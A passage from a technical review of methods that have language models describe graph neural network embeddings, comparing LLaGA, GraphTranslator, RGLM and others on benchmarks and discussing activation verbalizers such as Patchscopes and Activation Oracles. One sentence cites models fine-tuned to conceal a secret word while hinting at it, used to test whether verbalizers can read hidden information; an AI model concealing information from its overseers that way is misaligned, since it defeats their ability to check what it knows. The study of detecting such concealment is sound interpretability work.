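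$$s_{\text{own}} - s_{\text{random}} = (s_{\text{own}} - s_{\text{label}}) + (s_{\text{label}} - s_{\text{random}}).$$

The first bracket measures how much the description reflects what is specific to the node, and the second measures how much it reflects the node's field. Chen, Zhao and colleagues report something close to the sum, so we can't tell how much of the 0.40 comes from each. The first two published examples suggest that the node-specific part isn't zero, but they are hand-picked.

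A still harder baseline would use the texts of a node's neighbours. *Text-space Graph Foundation Models* (2024) lists homophily ratios, which measure how often linked nodes share a label. The ratio is 0.66 for ogbn-arxiv and about 0.8 for Cora, PubMed and ogbn-products. Linked papers probably also share narrower topics than their labels indicate. This baseline is especially relevant to GNN embeddings, which combine information from a node and its neighbours. A description that fits the neighbours as well as the node may summarise that part of the graph well, but it doesn't identify the node.

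Retrieval would test how closely a description matches its node. *ConGraT* (2023) takes a piece of text and ranks all the nodes by how similar their embeddings are to it. Among 1,996 PubMed articles on diabetes, the best model placed the correct one in the top ten 94.3% of the time. The test used real texts, but it would also work with generated descriptions. If the three kinds of diabetes were equally common, a description that gave only the kind would fit about 665 articles equally well, and the correct one would be in the top ten only 1.5% of the time.

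### GraphTranslator's results

GraphTranslator, which uses the language model ChatGLM2-6B to describe the output of a trained GNN, gave the correct subject area as its first choice for 28.48% of 4,000 test papers from ogbn-arxiv. Zhang, Fan and colleagues had not trained it on the subject labels. When they instead gave ChatGLM2-6B the raw texts of the paper and its neighbours, it was right for 17.90% of the papers, and with the paper's text alone it was right for 14.07%.

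The published prompt for this task contains a summary of the paper, a summary of related papers, and a request for the five most likely categories. GraphTranslator therefore appears to choose the category from its own description of the vector. If so, the 28.48% reflects how much information about the subject area the description preserves in a form that a model as capable as ChatGLM2-6B can use.

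At first it seems strange that a vector works better than text, because GraphSAGE computed the vector from features of the same kind of text, so it is unlikely to contain more about a paper's topic. Zhang, Fan and colleagues suggest that raw text is noisy and too complex for the language model. This seems right, but it means the comparison depends heavily on the model. *Agentic Graph Token Reasoning* (Peng and Yang, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, got 66.5% on a different sample of ogbn-arxiv from titles and abstracts alone, also without training on the task. So the 17.90% reflects the limits of ChatGLM2-6B more than how much one can learn from the text.

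The results for Taobao users are mixed. GraphTranslator's accuracy in classifying users as single, married or a parent was 35.33%, only about two points above guessing. Its accuracy on whether a user owns a cat was 50.99%, compared with 58.55% for the model given the raw text of the user and friends, counting only valid answers. Zhang, Fan and colleagues emphasise that GraphTranslator found 95.69% of the cat owners and had the higher F1 score, which combines the share of owners a model finds with the share of its "yes" answers that are correct. But a model that answered "yes" for everyone would find all the owners. If half the users had cats, its F1 score would be 66.7%, slightly above GraphTranslator's 66.14%, so the translated vector seems to have been almost useless for this question.

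Zhang, Fan and colleagues also tested open questions about 100 Taobao users. They asked the models to summarize each user's interests, then to identify the interests the user's friends share, and finally to explain why the user became friends with them. GraphTranslator received the translated vector only with the first question. The comparison model received the raw texts of the user and the friends. Human volunteers and ChatGPT graded the answers from A to D. An A meant the answer was correct and concise, with accurate reasoning.

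GraphTranslator got 210 A grades and the comparison model got 203. With three hundred answers from each model, a difference of seven could easily be chance. Still, it is impressive that answers based on a vector did about as well as answers based on the full text. The criteria may have favored GraphTranslator, since they reward concise answers and it was trained on summaries. In the one case the paper prints in full, the raw-text prompt was over 1,000 words long. The comparison model listed specific products, some of which belonged to the friends, while GraphTranslator correctly identified cars as the shared interest.

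The third question is a poor test of accuracy because the graph records that two users are connected, but not why they became friends. In the published example, GraphTranslator gave similar hobbies, maintaining the friendship and the influence of friends as reasons. Anyone who knew only that these people all liked cars could have written this. Graders can check whether the shared interest is real, but they can only judge whether the rest sounds plausible. An A for this answer is no evidence that the vector contains the reasons given. Zhang, Fan and colleagues say that open-ended tasks still need a proper evaluation set and suitable metrics.

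### Scores from 2026

In *GraphInfer-Bench*, Peng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) classify LLaGA's original description task as weak because a model can solve it by paraphrasing one node's title. Their version hides the title of a central node, so the model has to infer the node's subject from the surrounding graph and give its reasons in a few sentences. They compared the model's answer with the true label, and its reasons with a reference paragraph written by another language model.

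LLaGA and six other systems that use graph tokens were retrained with the same text encoder. On ogbn-arxiv, LLaGA named the right subject 47.5% of the time, and its reasons had a similarity of 0.65 to the reference. On a graph of US patents with 19 classes, it was right only 6.3% of the time, barely better than guessing, yet the similarity was still 0.60. Judged by similarity alone, LLaGA would seem to do about equally well on both graphs.

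The answer format caused some of the errors on patents. The correct answers are codes with a short title, but the model often wrote a phrase like "Cryptographic protocols" instead, so the accuracy may understate its performance. But when Peng and colleagues added the titles of neighbouring patents to the prompt and retrained LLaGA on the same examples, its accuracy rose to 49.7%. The examples were evidently enough to learn the format, and the neighbours' titles contained information that LLaGA had failed to get from the graph tokens.

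On other graphs, the usual mistake was a wrong but related label, such as "Computer Vision" for a paper on graphics. Such mistakes lower similarity scores only slightly, by an amount that depends on the encoder. For LLaGA's patent answers, three encoders gave average similarities of 0.65, 0.60 and 0.90. LLaGA's original score of 0.62 on ogbn-arxiv therefore means little without a baseline from the same encoder.

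Similarity has some value as a measure. GraphGPT, another of the seven systems, was right for only 2.5% of the ogbn-arxiv papers, and its similarity score was 0.29 with the same encoder that produced LLaGA's 0.65. With the encoder that produced the highest scores, however, GraphGPT still scored 0.87.

Peng and Yang give examples of descriptions that match a paper's field but not the paper itself. They trained a language model to reproduce a paper's title and abstract from graph tokens, some of which summarise a wider neighbourhood or a whole cluster of papers. One example is a paper on recognising human activities from encoded signals. From the tokens for its surroundings, the model produced "deep learning for image captioning" and a similar phrase about image classification. Both belong to computer vision, the paper's subject area, but neither mentions activities or signals. For a paper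 on the language model ALBERT, the model wrote about text generation. Peng and Yang conclude that the tokens hold enough information to place a paper in its field but not enough to reconstruct its text. Such a description could easily beat the random-pair baseline, but it would match the paper little better than the abstract of another paper in the same field.

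## Does the language model understand the graph tokens it is given?

A description can be vague because the graph token lacks information or because the language model fails to use information the token contains. The text may look the same in both cases, but it understates what the token contains only in the second case.

### Present in a token, or used by the model

Information is present in a token if some procedure can recover it, for example a small classifier trained for the purpose. The language model uses the information if changing it in the token changes what the model writes. Let $y(t, q)$ be the output for token $t$ and request $q$. The model uses a property for that request if

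$$y(t, q) \neq y(t', q)$$

for two tokens $t$ and $t'$ that differ in the property and in little else. Presence depends only on the token, but use also depends on the model and the request. GraphSAGE gave paper A the vector (1, 0, 0, 1), which contains both A's own topic and its neighbours' topic. A model asked only for A's own topic could answer correctly without using the last two numbers.

Replacing a graph token to test whether a model uses it can exaggerate the model's dependence on the graph if the replacement is badly chosen. Di Francesco and colleagues tested G-Retriever, a question-answering system, on three data sets. When they replaced its graph token with the average of all training tokens, accuracy fell by less than two points, so the model hardly needed any information about the particular graph. When they used zeros instead, accuracy fell by 60 to 82 points, because the model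 needed a vector with roughly the usual values in that place.

They also found a clear case in which the tokens contained information that the model did not use. After they changed how G-Retriever's tokens were trained, the tokens for one set of small graphs differed a good deal from one another. A simple mapping from the token to the graph's text gave the correct graph a median rank of 41, compared with 139 for a constant token. Yet giving the model another graph's token made no clear difference to its answers, even when the prompt no longer described the graph in words.

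### The same tokens with different requests

In *Revisiting Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) kept the graph tokens the same and changed the request. Their test, GTEval, covers six systems as released, with no further training. Two of them are LLaGA and GraphTranslator. Of the other four, GraphGPT and TEA-GLM project the output of a GNN and also put the node's text in the prompt. InstructGLM projects simple features, such as word counts, and lists a node's links in words. GOFA builds GNN layers into one language model and passes the result to another.

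The original task is to name a node's category. One example is a paper from ogbn-arxiv about errors in convolutional neural networks, labelled machine learning. LLaGA receives the graph tokens and a list of 40 subject areas, and has to say which one the center node belongs to. GTEval changes this request in four ways:

- Rephrasing changes only the wording, for example from "Given a node-centered graph" to "Using the node-centric graph". The correct answer is still machine learning.
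- Relabeling replaces the 40 areas with broader ones, such as "Theoretical Computer Science". The correct answer becomes "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning".
- Reversing asks for the least probable of the 40 areas. Cryptography would be acceptable, but machine learning would be wrong.
- Randomizing replaces the question with an irrelevant sentence, such as one about ducks planning a concert in the park, and keeps the list of areas. Any answer that names no area is correct.

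Zhang, Yu and colleagues wrote ten versions of each change with ChatGPT's help and had experts check them. The table gives average scores in percent. Each system was run on its own set of graphs, so small differences between rows mean little. The last row is for GPT-3.5, which received the paper's text instead of graph tokens.

| System | Original | Rephrased | New labels | Reversed | Irrelevant sentence |
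|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaGA | 84.29 | 81.54 | 13.52 | 2.70 | 3.03 |
| GOFA | 69.98 | 68.74 | 74.56 | 3.00 | 4.13 |
| InstructGLM | 82.44 | 56.42 | invalid output | 14.63 | invalid output |
| GraphGPT | 53.96 | 44.14 | 36.49 | 47.61 | 82.37 |
| TEA-GLM | 47.47 | 35.73 | 35.28 | 55.52 | 60.31 |
| GraphTranslator | 26.59 | 16.02 | 20.90 | 70.71 | 91.11 |
| GPT-3.5 with text | 66.76 | 67.77 | 60.26 | 89.60 | 97.45 |

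LLaGA performs well when the request is rephrased, but the other columns suggest that this is because the request has little effect on its output. The reversed test asks for the least probable category and counts only nodes that LLaGA had classified correctly before. LLaGA gave the same correct label for about 97% of them. It also named a category about 97% of the time in response to the irrelevant sentence. With new labels, it was right for 40.30% of papers in PubMed but only 1.19% in ogbn-arxiv. GOFA handled new labels well, but its answers were just as rigid as LLaGA's on the reversed and irrelevant tests.

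Other systems are too sensitive to wording. InstructGLM's accuracy on Cora fell from 78.59% to an average of 39.24% when only the phrasing changed, with a standard deviation of almost 20 points between phrasings. GraphGPT fell from 62.50% to 39.80% on ogbn-arxiv. GraphTranslator, which matters here because it describes a trained GNN's output, lost about two fifths of its accuracy.

A system that produced only nonsense would score 100% in both of the last two columns, because Reversing accepts any output except the correct original label and Randomizing accepts any output without a label. The high scores there are therefore much less informative than low ones would be. A low score means that the system kept giving labels when it had not been asked for one.

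GPT-3.5's results show that a language model can handle all these requests when it has the text. But GPT-3.5 is more capable than the language models in the six systems, so part of its advantage may have nothing to do with graph tokens. A fairer comparison would give the paper's text to Vicuna-7B, the model inside LLaGA.

LLaGA's rigidity is surprising because its training left Vicuna unchanged. The projector probably learned to produce vectors that make Vicuna output a label regardless of the surrounding text. If so, LLaGA's graph tokens work partly as an instruction, as G-Retriever's do, but they also carry plenty of information about the node, which G-Retriever's do not.

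Newer systems are still sensitive to prompt wording, though less severely. In *GraspLLM*, Feng, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested their system with two prompts not used in training. With the more unusual one, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 55.7% on Cora and from 55.4% to 40.8% on a graph of photography products. These prompts also contained the node's text, so the language model did not have to rely on the graph tokens alone.

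### What the tokens still contain

Zhang, Yu and colleagues then looked for where information gets lost. They first damaged the graphs, but not the texts, with PRBCD, an algorithm that searches for harmful changes to the edges. For each node, it could make as many changes as the node had edges.

| System | Cora, original | Cora, attacked | PubMed, original | PubMed, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
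| Graph convolutional network | 89.85% | 23.43% | 80.88% | 23.58% |
| LLaGA | 87.45% | 48.71% | 92.13% | 60.29% |

The scores of GraphGPT and TEA-GLM barely changed. On PubMed, for example, GraphGPT's went from 80.71% to 80.46%. Both models receive the node's text in the prompt, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on that text.

LLaGA's large drop shows that it uses the vectors of neighbouring nodes. It lost only about two points on ogbn-arxiv in the earlier test without any neighbours. The drop may be larger here because the graphs differ and because false neighbours can do more harm than missing ones. If a paper's own vector indicates one topic and most of its neighbours' vectors indicate another, the model may predict the neighbours' topic. A description could likewise present the neighbours' topic as the paper's own.

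Two other studies support the conclusion that when the prompt includes text, most of the model's performance comes from that text. *When Structure Doesn't Help* (Xu, You and Ma, 2025) found that language models did well with node texts alone, and that most ways of adding the graph's structure helped little or hurt. *A Graph Talks, But Who's Listening?* (Petkar, K and colleagues, 2025) replaced the graph tokens with trained vectors that were the same for every node. With Llama-3-8B and the text of each paper in ogbn-arxiv, this scored 76.03%, compared with 75.49% for a system that used real graph tokens.

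The result was the reverse on Cora, where the constant vectors got 28.69% and the graph tokens got 86.72%. A linear classifier trained on the tokens nearly matched the full system, so Petkar and colleagues describe the language model as little more than a compute-heavy decoder. They also conclude that Cora's texts are not enough to classify its papers. That seems doubtful, since in GTEval, GPT-3.5 got 67.15% from Cora's texts without any training. The constant vectors may simply have failed to train. Either way, the linear classifier's result shows that a paper's topic is easy to extract from the tokens.

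GTEval reached a similar conclusion about LLaGA. It plotted LLaGA's vectors for Cora in two dimensions before and after the projector, and papers with the same label formed tighter groups afterwards. It also trained a GNN to predict links from the graph tokens. This GNN did about as well as one trained on the original embeddings, and both beat random features. However, this doesn't prove that the tokens record the links themselves, because papers on similar topics tend to cite each other, so a token that contained only a paper's topic would also help to predict links.

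The language model also gives the graph tokens some attention, meaning that it gives them some weight when combining information from the prompt. In LLaGA, this was true of early, middle and late layers. But LLaGA gave the least attention to the words that distinguished a changed request from the original, such as "least probable", while GraphGPT gave such words more. This fits LLaGA's insensitivity to changes in the request, although attention alone doesn't show what information a model uses.

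### Training on more kinds of request

One remedy is to vary the requests during training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues retrained LLaGA and GraphGPT with ten rephrased and ten relabeled versions of the request, without increasing the number of training examples. LLaGA's accuracy with new labels on ogbn-arxiv rose from 1.19% to 82.58%. This is higher than its accuracy with the original labels (75.61%), probably because the new categories are broader.

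The embeddings were the same as before, so they had already contained enough information to choose among the new categories. LLaGA had failed because its training had never required it to connect that information with other names.

But the improvement did not extend to requests that were still missing from the training. More varied training taught the models to recognize more wordings of the same question, and also made them more likely to answer that question when the prompt did not ask it. LLaGA's average score for reversed requests on the three citation graphs fell to 1.56%, and it now named a category every time it received an irrelevant sentence. On PubMed, GraphGPT's score for irrelevant sentences fell from 58.27% to 16.40%.

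### The tokens with the largest activations

Looking inside the language model might show which graph tokens matter. As the model processes a prompt, it computes a list of internal values, called activations, for each token in every layer. Researchers have found that a few tokens in ordinary text, known as sinks, have extremely large activations and often receive a lot of attention without carrying much meaning.

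Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Graph Tokens Sink*, looked for sinks among the graph tokens of LLaGA and TEA-GLM. They tested node classification and link prediction on Cora, PubMed and ogbn-arxiv. In LLaGA, the two graph tokens with the largest activations were always padding tokens, which stand in for missing neighbours, and the token for the node itself was never a sink.

They then removed tokens and measured classification accuracy again. As a control, they removed two random non-sink tokens and averaged the results over 15 draws.

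| System and graph | All tokens | Without the two largest sinks | Without two random other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaGA, ogbn-arxiv | 77.00% | 77.00% | 74.36% |
| LLaGA, Cora | 88.40% | 88.00% | 80.48% |
| LLaGA, PubMed | 94.60% | 95.00% | 89.16% |
| TEA-GLM, ogbn-arxiv | 56.67% | 56.67% | 44.40% |
| TEA-GLM, Cora | 13.33% | 13.00% | 12.80% |
| TEA-GLM, PubMed | 83.67% | 83.67% | 83.40% |

Removing the sinks had almost no effect on accuracy, while removing ordinary tokens often lowered it. Some of LLaGA's drop may have occurred because the ordinary tokens removed sometimes included the token for the node itself, which contains the paper's own text. The difference was smaller for link prediction. On PubMed, for example, LLaGA's accuracy stayed close to the original 87% after removing either kind of token.

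TEA-GLM has only five graph tokens. Removing two ordinary ones lowered its score by 12 points on ogbn-arxiv, the graph it was trained on, but had a negligible effect on Cora and PubMed, which it had not seen in training. On those two graphs, the tokens may have contributed little beyond the text already in the prompt.

Attention was also a poor guide to importance. In TEA-GLM, the sinks were mostly the first two graph tokens, but later graph tokens often received more attention. In LLaGA, padding sinks received more attention when a node had fewer real neighbours, so a high average attention to graph tokens can include attention to padding.

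Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also swapped the positions of sinks and ordinary tokens, and LLaGA's accuracy fell by less than one point. They take this as further evidence that sinks are not tied to the graph's structure. But the swap is weaker evidence than the removal experiment, because each of LLaGA's vectors includes a code for its place in the tree, and a token keeps that information when it is moved.

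Finally, they translated TEA-GLM's internal states into words with the logit lens, which treats a token's state in a given layer as if it came from the last layer, where the model turns states into probabilities for the next word. From about layer 20, the first two graph tokens most often came out as "paper". The others mostly gave word fragments, punctuation or general terms, usually with low probability. Category names and terms for the graph's structure rarely appeared.

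This suggests that the tokens mark the general domain, scientific papers, more clearly than a particular topic. But this method can miss information that a state contains, just as the word table missed much of the information in Krojer and colleagues' image vectors. TEA-GLM's large loss on ogbn-arxiv also shows that its tokens contain more information than the word "paper".

### From categories to descriptions

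GTEval tests only classification, and the sink study tests only classification and link prediction. Neither evaluates descriptions, so any conclusion about descriptions is an inference from these tasks.

The inference is strongest for LLaGA, because its general version uses the same projector and frozen language model for both categories and descriptions. If its tokens trigger a trained answer almost regardless of the request, they may well do the same when a user asks for a description. A user might ask LLaGA to mention only what the vector determines, or to separate the paper's topic from its neighbours' topics. LLaGA was not trained on either request, and the results for reversed requests suggest that it would give its standard answer anyway. That answer would then seem to meet the user's condition, even though the condition had no effect on it.

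The inference has several weak points. LLaGA was trained to produce descriptions in response to a particular request, whereas GTEval's most damaging results come from unfamiliar requests. A model can extract a lot of information from a token but be able to use it only for the task it was trained on. LLaGA's failure to name the least probable category is therefore not evidence that its usual descriptions are wrong.

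Classification also requires much less information than description. Choosing one of 40 categories takes at most $\log_2 40 \approx 5.3$ bits, and a few sentences about a paper can contain far more. Removing a token may leave the category unchanged but remove a detail from the description. For example, padding doesn't help identify a paper's topic, but it would matter for a description that mentioned the number of neighbours.

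The finding that models rely on text in the prompt applies to systems that supply a node's text along with its vector, such as the one in *From Nodes to Narratives*. It doesn't apply to LLaGA's descriptions, because the prompt for those contains no text about the node.

Another reason for caution is that all six systems in GTEval use language models released in 2023, with 6 or 7 billion parameters. Stronger models might follow unfamiliar requests better, but they would not restore information that a projector had already lost. It would be easy to test descriptions directly by rephrasing the request or adding a condition, then checking whether their content changes as it should.

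### Making the model reconstruct the graph

Zhang, Wang and colleagues proposed a loss for reconstructing the graph as a remedy for text-only training. The loss is part of a method called RGLM, which uses LLaGA's tree-shaped sequence. For each node $i$, RGLM averages the language model's final states at all the places where the node appears to get a vector $h_i$.

One version, RGLM-Decoder, trains two small networks on these vectors. The first, $d_f$, has to recover the node's original text vector $z_i$, and the second has to predict which nodes share an edge. The total loss is

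$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \lambda_f \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{i \in V} \lVert d_f(h_i) - z_i \rVert^2 + \lambda_s L_{\text{edges}},$$

where $L_{\text{text}}$ is the usual loss for the target text, $V$ is the set of nodes in the sequence, $L_{\text{edges}}$ penalizes wrong predictions about edges, and $\lambda_f$ and $\lambda_s$ set the weight of each part.

The other two versions use the embeddings of a separately trained GNN instead. RGLM-Similarizer is trained to produce a vector that points in the same direction as the GNN's embedding of the node. RGLM-Denoiser adds random noise to that embedding and is trained to estimate the noise using $h_i$. These versions are closer to the goal of explaining a GNN because they train the language model to preserve what the GNN computed.

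Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared RGLM with LLaGA using the same text encoder. The results for RGLM-Decoder are typical.

| Task and system | Cora | PubMed | ogbn-arxiv | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, LLaGA | 88.75% | 90.34% | 74.61% | 66.38% |
| Classification, RGLM-Decoder | 89.85% | 91.15% | 75.00% | 68.64% |
| Link prediction, LLaGA | 82.21% | 91.78% | not reported | 79.73% |
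| Link prediction, RGLM-Decoder | 88.97% | 94.84% | not reported | 81.90% |

Classification improved modestly, by 0.4 to 2.3 points. Link prediction improved by 2.2 to 6.8 points, which makes sense because RGLM-Decoder's training includes predicting edges.

RGLM consistently did worse when trained the same way but without the reconstruction loss, so reconstruction itself seems to help. Comparing RGLM with LLaGA doesn't isolate this effect, because RGLM also fine-tunes the language model, which LLaGA leaves frozen.

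The theory behind RGLM is less convincing than the experiments. It rests on the inequality

$$I(x_t; s^G \mid s_{<t}) \leq I(G; s^G),$$

where the left side is the contribution of the graph tokens to the next word, as in the earlier equation, and the right side is how much information the model's states at those tokens contain about the graph $G$. Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that raising the right side leaves room for a larger contribution. But if every graph already produces slightly different states, those states identify the graph completely, and the right side cannot get any larger. Reconstruction probably helps by making the information easier to extract, which the inequality doesn't measure. Even then, a higher limit doesn't force the model to use more.

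RGLM gave the real graph tokens more attention than LLaGA did, but this doesn't prove that it used them. Di Francesco and colleagues tested use more directly after repairing G-Retriever's tokens. On questions about the contents of images, giving the repaired model another graph's token lowered its accuracy by 5.3 points, so it was using information about the graph. Yet its overall accuracy was 72.50%, compared with 81.35% for the original system, which barely used the token. With a different language model and different questions, the same repair raised accuracy from 57.13% to 65.79%. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how much a model uses its graph tokens.

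Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained RGLM partly on node descriptions in an experiment on transfer from ogbn-arxiv to Cora and PubMed. They scored the models on classification and link prediction, but not on the descriptions. GTEval, which several of the same researchers published soon afterwards, doesn't include RGLM, so it remains open whether a model trained to reconstruct the graph would respond correctly to an unfamiliar request.

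## Does a description report the vector or what the verbalizer already knows?

Suppose a verbalizer receives the GraphSAGE embedding of paper A, the theory paper whose two neighbours are neural network papers, and writes "a theory paper that proves generalisation bounds". Even if this is correct, we don't know where the content came from. The vector may encode that A is about theory, but if the prompt also includes A's abstract, the verbalizer could have written this without the vector. It may also have guessed the generalisation bounds because many theory papers contain them.

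Researchers who use verbalizers to explain language model internals have the same problem, and they have tested for it more thoroughly than graph researchers have.

### Privileged information

In that work, a target language model processes a text, and a verbalizer receives some of the resulting activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, call information privileged if one can get it by inspecting the target's internal states but not by black-box access, such as prompting. The text itself isn't privileged, because anyone who ran the target on it already has it.

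*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) writes the same idea as a difference between two sets,

$$A_h(h) \setminus A_{\text{input}}(\pi),$$

where $A_h(h)$ contains the accounts that an activation $h$ supports and $A_{\text{input}}(\pi)$ those that the input to the run $\pi$ already supports. Only here can someone who reads activations do better than someone who reads the transcript.

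Li and colleagues tested two methods. One, Patchscopes, needs no training if the verbalizer is a copy of the target. It takes the target's activation for the last token of the text and inserts it into the verbalizer while the verbalizer processes a prompt such as "The name of the city is". The verbalizer then completes the sentence. Following earlier work, they inserted the activation at each layer in turn and counted Patchscopes as correct if any of the outputs contained the right answer.

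Latent interpretation tuning (LIT) fine-tunes the verbalizer on questions and answers about activations, and gives it the activations for every token of the text. LIT is closer to ELM, LLaGA and GraphTranslator, which also learn from pairs of vectors and texts.

### Answering from the text alone

The first test used six kinds of facts, such as a country's currency, an athlete's sport and the company that makes a product. For example, the target processed a text that mentioned a country, and the verbalizer had to name the country's currency. For comparison, Li and colleagues gave the text and the question to the same language model without any activations. They also trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations of all its tokens, and had the language model answer from the reconstruction. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over the six kinds of facts.

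| What the answering model received | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, with LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Activations, with Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| The original text | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| The reconstructed text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

LIT did no better than a model with no access to the target. The Patchscopes figure for Llama 3 is also unstable, because it rose to 0.49 when Li and colleagues ran the evaluations one after another instead of in parallel.

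LIT never received the text, so it had to get at least the name of the country from the activations. But it could then have supplied the currency from its own training. The test gives the same score whether LIT did that or reported a fact that the target model had retrieved.

The reconstructions were almost word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share. Reconstructions from a single activation scored 13 at best, and one of them turned "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". Answers based on these poorer texts were still right about 31% of the time, compared with 38% for Patchscopes, which had an attempt at each of 32 layers. Patchscopes had a larger lead on questions about which sport an athlete plays, with 0.73 against 0.49, so recovering the text explains much of its success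 but perhaps not all.

### How much text a single vector gives away

The single-vector case matters most for graphs, because a GNN gives each node one vector. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) introduced Vec2Text, which drafts a text from its embedding and then corrects the draft over several rounds. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) applied Vec2Text to a commercial text encoder, text-embedding-3-small, using texts of 60 to 80 characters. It recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

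As texts get longer, reconstructions lose the details before the topic. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) reconstructed Wikipedia passages from a language model's activation for the last token, recovering roughly half the tokens of 16-token passages. Their score for matching words fell from about 0.60 for 8-token passages to 0.36 for 64-token passages, while the topic survived much better. When they adapted Vec2Text to the same task, it turned the opening of an article on Phil LaMarr, an American actor and comedian born in January 1967, into one about "David A. Smith", an American actor born in December 1964. The sentence's form and the profession are right, but the name and date are made up. A node description can go wrong in the same way, and an abstract is longer than any of these passages.

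As a control, Zhao and colleagues also trained the system on activations paired with unrelated texts, so that it could learn only what Wikipedia passages are generally like. This version's scores fell sharply, so the original system must have got much of its content from the activations.

Input recovery has been applied to graphs as well as text. *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024), a survey, describes a method that rebuilds a graph from its DeepWalk embeddings. The rebuilt graph can preserve the original's communities but may lose individual edges and triangle density.

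### When the target and the verbalizer have learned different things

To separate the target's knowledge from the verbalizer's, Li and colleagues invented 72 people and gave each a country and a favourite food, drink, kind of music, sport and board game. They trained the target, but not the verbalizer, on 500 biographies and interviews for each person. The target then processed "My name is" followed by one of the names, and the verbalizer had to state that person's country and favourites.

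The data set, PersonaQA, has three versions. In the original, the facts fit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. The shuffled version assigns the same facts to different people, so Aziz comes from France and likes skiing. Everything is made up in the fantasy version, where Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays zephyrball. These are the shares of correct countries with Llama 3.

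| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LIT's 72% is not good evidence that it reads the target's knowledge, because it scored only 3% on shuffled facts, which the target had learned just as it had learned the original ones. When Li and colleagues graded the answers for the shuffled target against the original list, 94% matched. LIT evidently recovered the name from the activations and gave the country that the name suggests, even though the target had learned a different one.

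Patchscopes scored higher on shuffled sports and board games, at 0.24 and 0.27. Li and colleagues also asked a language model the same questions without any activations, giving it as many attempts as Patchscopes has layers to try, and the model scored 0.19 on both. Most of Patchscopes' apparent success may therefore come from having so many attempts.

The zeros for the fantasy version are harder to interpret. The target had learned the facts, since it could complete sentences about these people's countries with 86% accuracy. But the verbalizer had never encountered the word "Veloria" and would have had to spell it out from the activations.

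Li and colleagues then reversed the setup by training the verbalizer on a larger invented world and giving it activations from a target model that had not been trained on that world. A faithful verbalizer would have scored zero. LIT gave the "correct" invented facts 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes did so 24% to 50% of the time. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some of these answers may be lucky guesses, but even a guess that names an invented sport can only have come from the verbalizer's own training.

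Other verbalizers have done somewhat better. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalizers on about a million varied examples and tested them on their own version of the shuffled data set. The verbalizers got about 14% right on open models and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. The researchers also tested models that had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. From activations for prompts that didn't contain the word, the verbalizer named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used internal states.

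So a verbalizer can convey privileged information, at least sometimes. Karvonen and colleagues add that their verbalizers often answer with little basis, because they weren't trained to express uncertainty. A low score can also come from the target model rather than the verbalizer. The fine-tuned targets answered open questions about the invented people with over 80% accuracy but did little better than chance on yes/no questions, so their activations may not have firmly encoded the facts. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) also distinguishes what an activation contains from what a verbalizer can put into words.

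### Where the argument applies to graphs

A GNN's input includes the node's text, the neighbours' texts and the links. A description that restates the node's abstract may be true and still reveal nothing about what the GNN learned, just as a verbalizer that repeats a prompt reveals nothing about the target model. In both cases, the verbalizer can also add its own knowledge. For example, if it can identify a well-known film or paper from its vector, it can supply other details from memory.

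Part of this argument applies less well to graph models. A large language model can add a fact to its input, such as the currency of a country that the text only names. A GraphSAGE model applies the same small set of weights to every paper, so it cannot store many facts about each one. It mainly learns which features to keep and how to combine them. Its privileged information is therefore largely about what the embedding keeps and how it weights its inputs, such as whether it still distinguishes two topics, or how much a paper's own text counts relative to its neighbours'.

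One of Li and colleagues' criticisms is less damaging for graphs. They point out that their fact questions can show whether the target has removed information about the input, but not whether it has added any. Removal is a large part of what we want to know about a GNN. For example, the simple averaging GNN removed every difference between A and C. A correct description can show that the GNN preserved a topic, provided the verbalizer got the topic from the vector rather than guessing it.

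The source of a description is easier to identify when the embedding is made from links or ratings alone, because it contains no text that the description could restate. If a verbalizer receives only a vector fitted to a user's ratings and writes that the user likes horror films, the claim must come from the ratings or from what is common among users.

Some evidence suggests that language models can use such vectors. *Do LLMs Benefit from User and Item Embeddings in Recommendation Tasks?* (2026) gave a language model a user's embedding but not the list of items the user had chosen. On two of three data sets, beauty products and music, the model recommended items better than conventional systems under the same restriction. The task was recommendation rather than description, but the model had no user history to copy.

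Even when embeddings are trained on ratings, the verbalizer can fill gaps with plausible associations, like the good soundtrack in one of ELM's target profiles. The ratings are also available outside the embeddings, since whoever trained the embeddings has them. But a description based on the ratings can at least provide information missing from the films' plots.

### Controls for node embeddings

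Papers A and C show how one could tell whether a description reports the vector or what the verbalizer already knows. The simple averaging GNN gives both papers the vector (0.5, 0.5), while GraphSAGE gives A the vector (1, 0, 0, 1), whose last two numbers describe its neighbours.

The simplest control is a verbalizer that receives A's abstract and no vector. It should train on the same target descriptions as the original verbalizer, because otherwise it may do worse only because it wasn't trained for the task. If it scores as well as the original, the original's score is no evidence that the vector contributed anything. Differences on particular statements would be more informative. From the abstract alone, the verbalizer would probably predict that a theory paper's neighbours are theory papers too, which is wrong for A. If the verbalizer with the GraphSAGE vector correctly mentions neural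 networks, that information can't have come from A's abstract.

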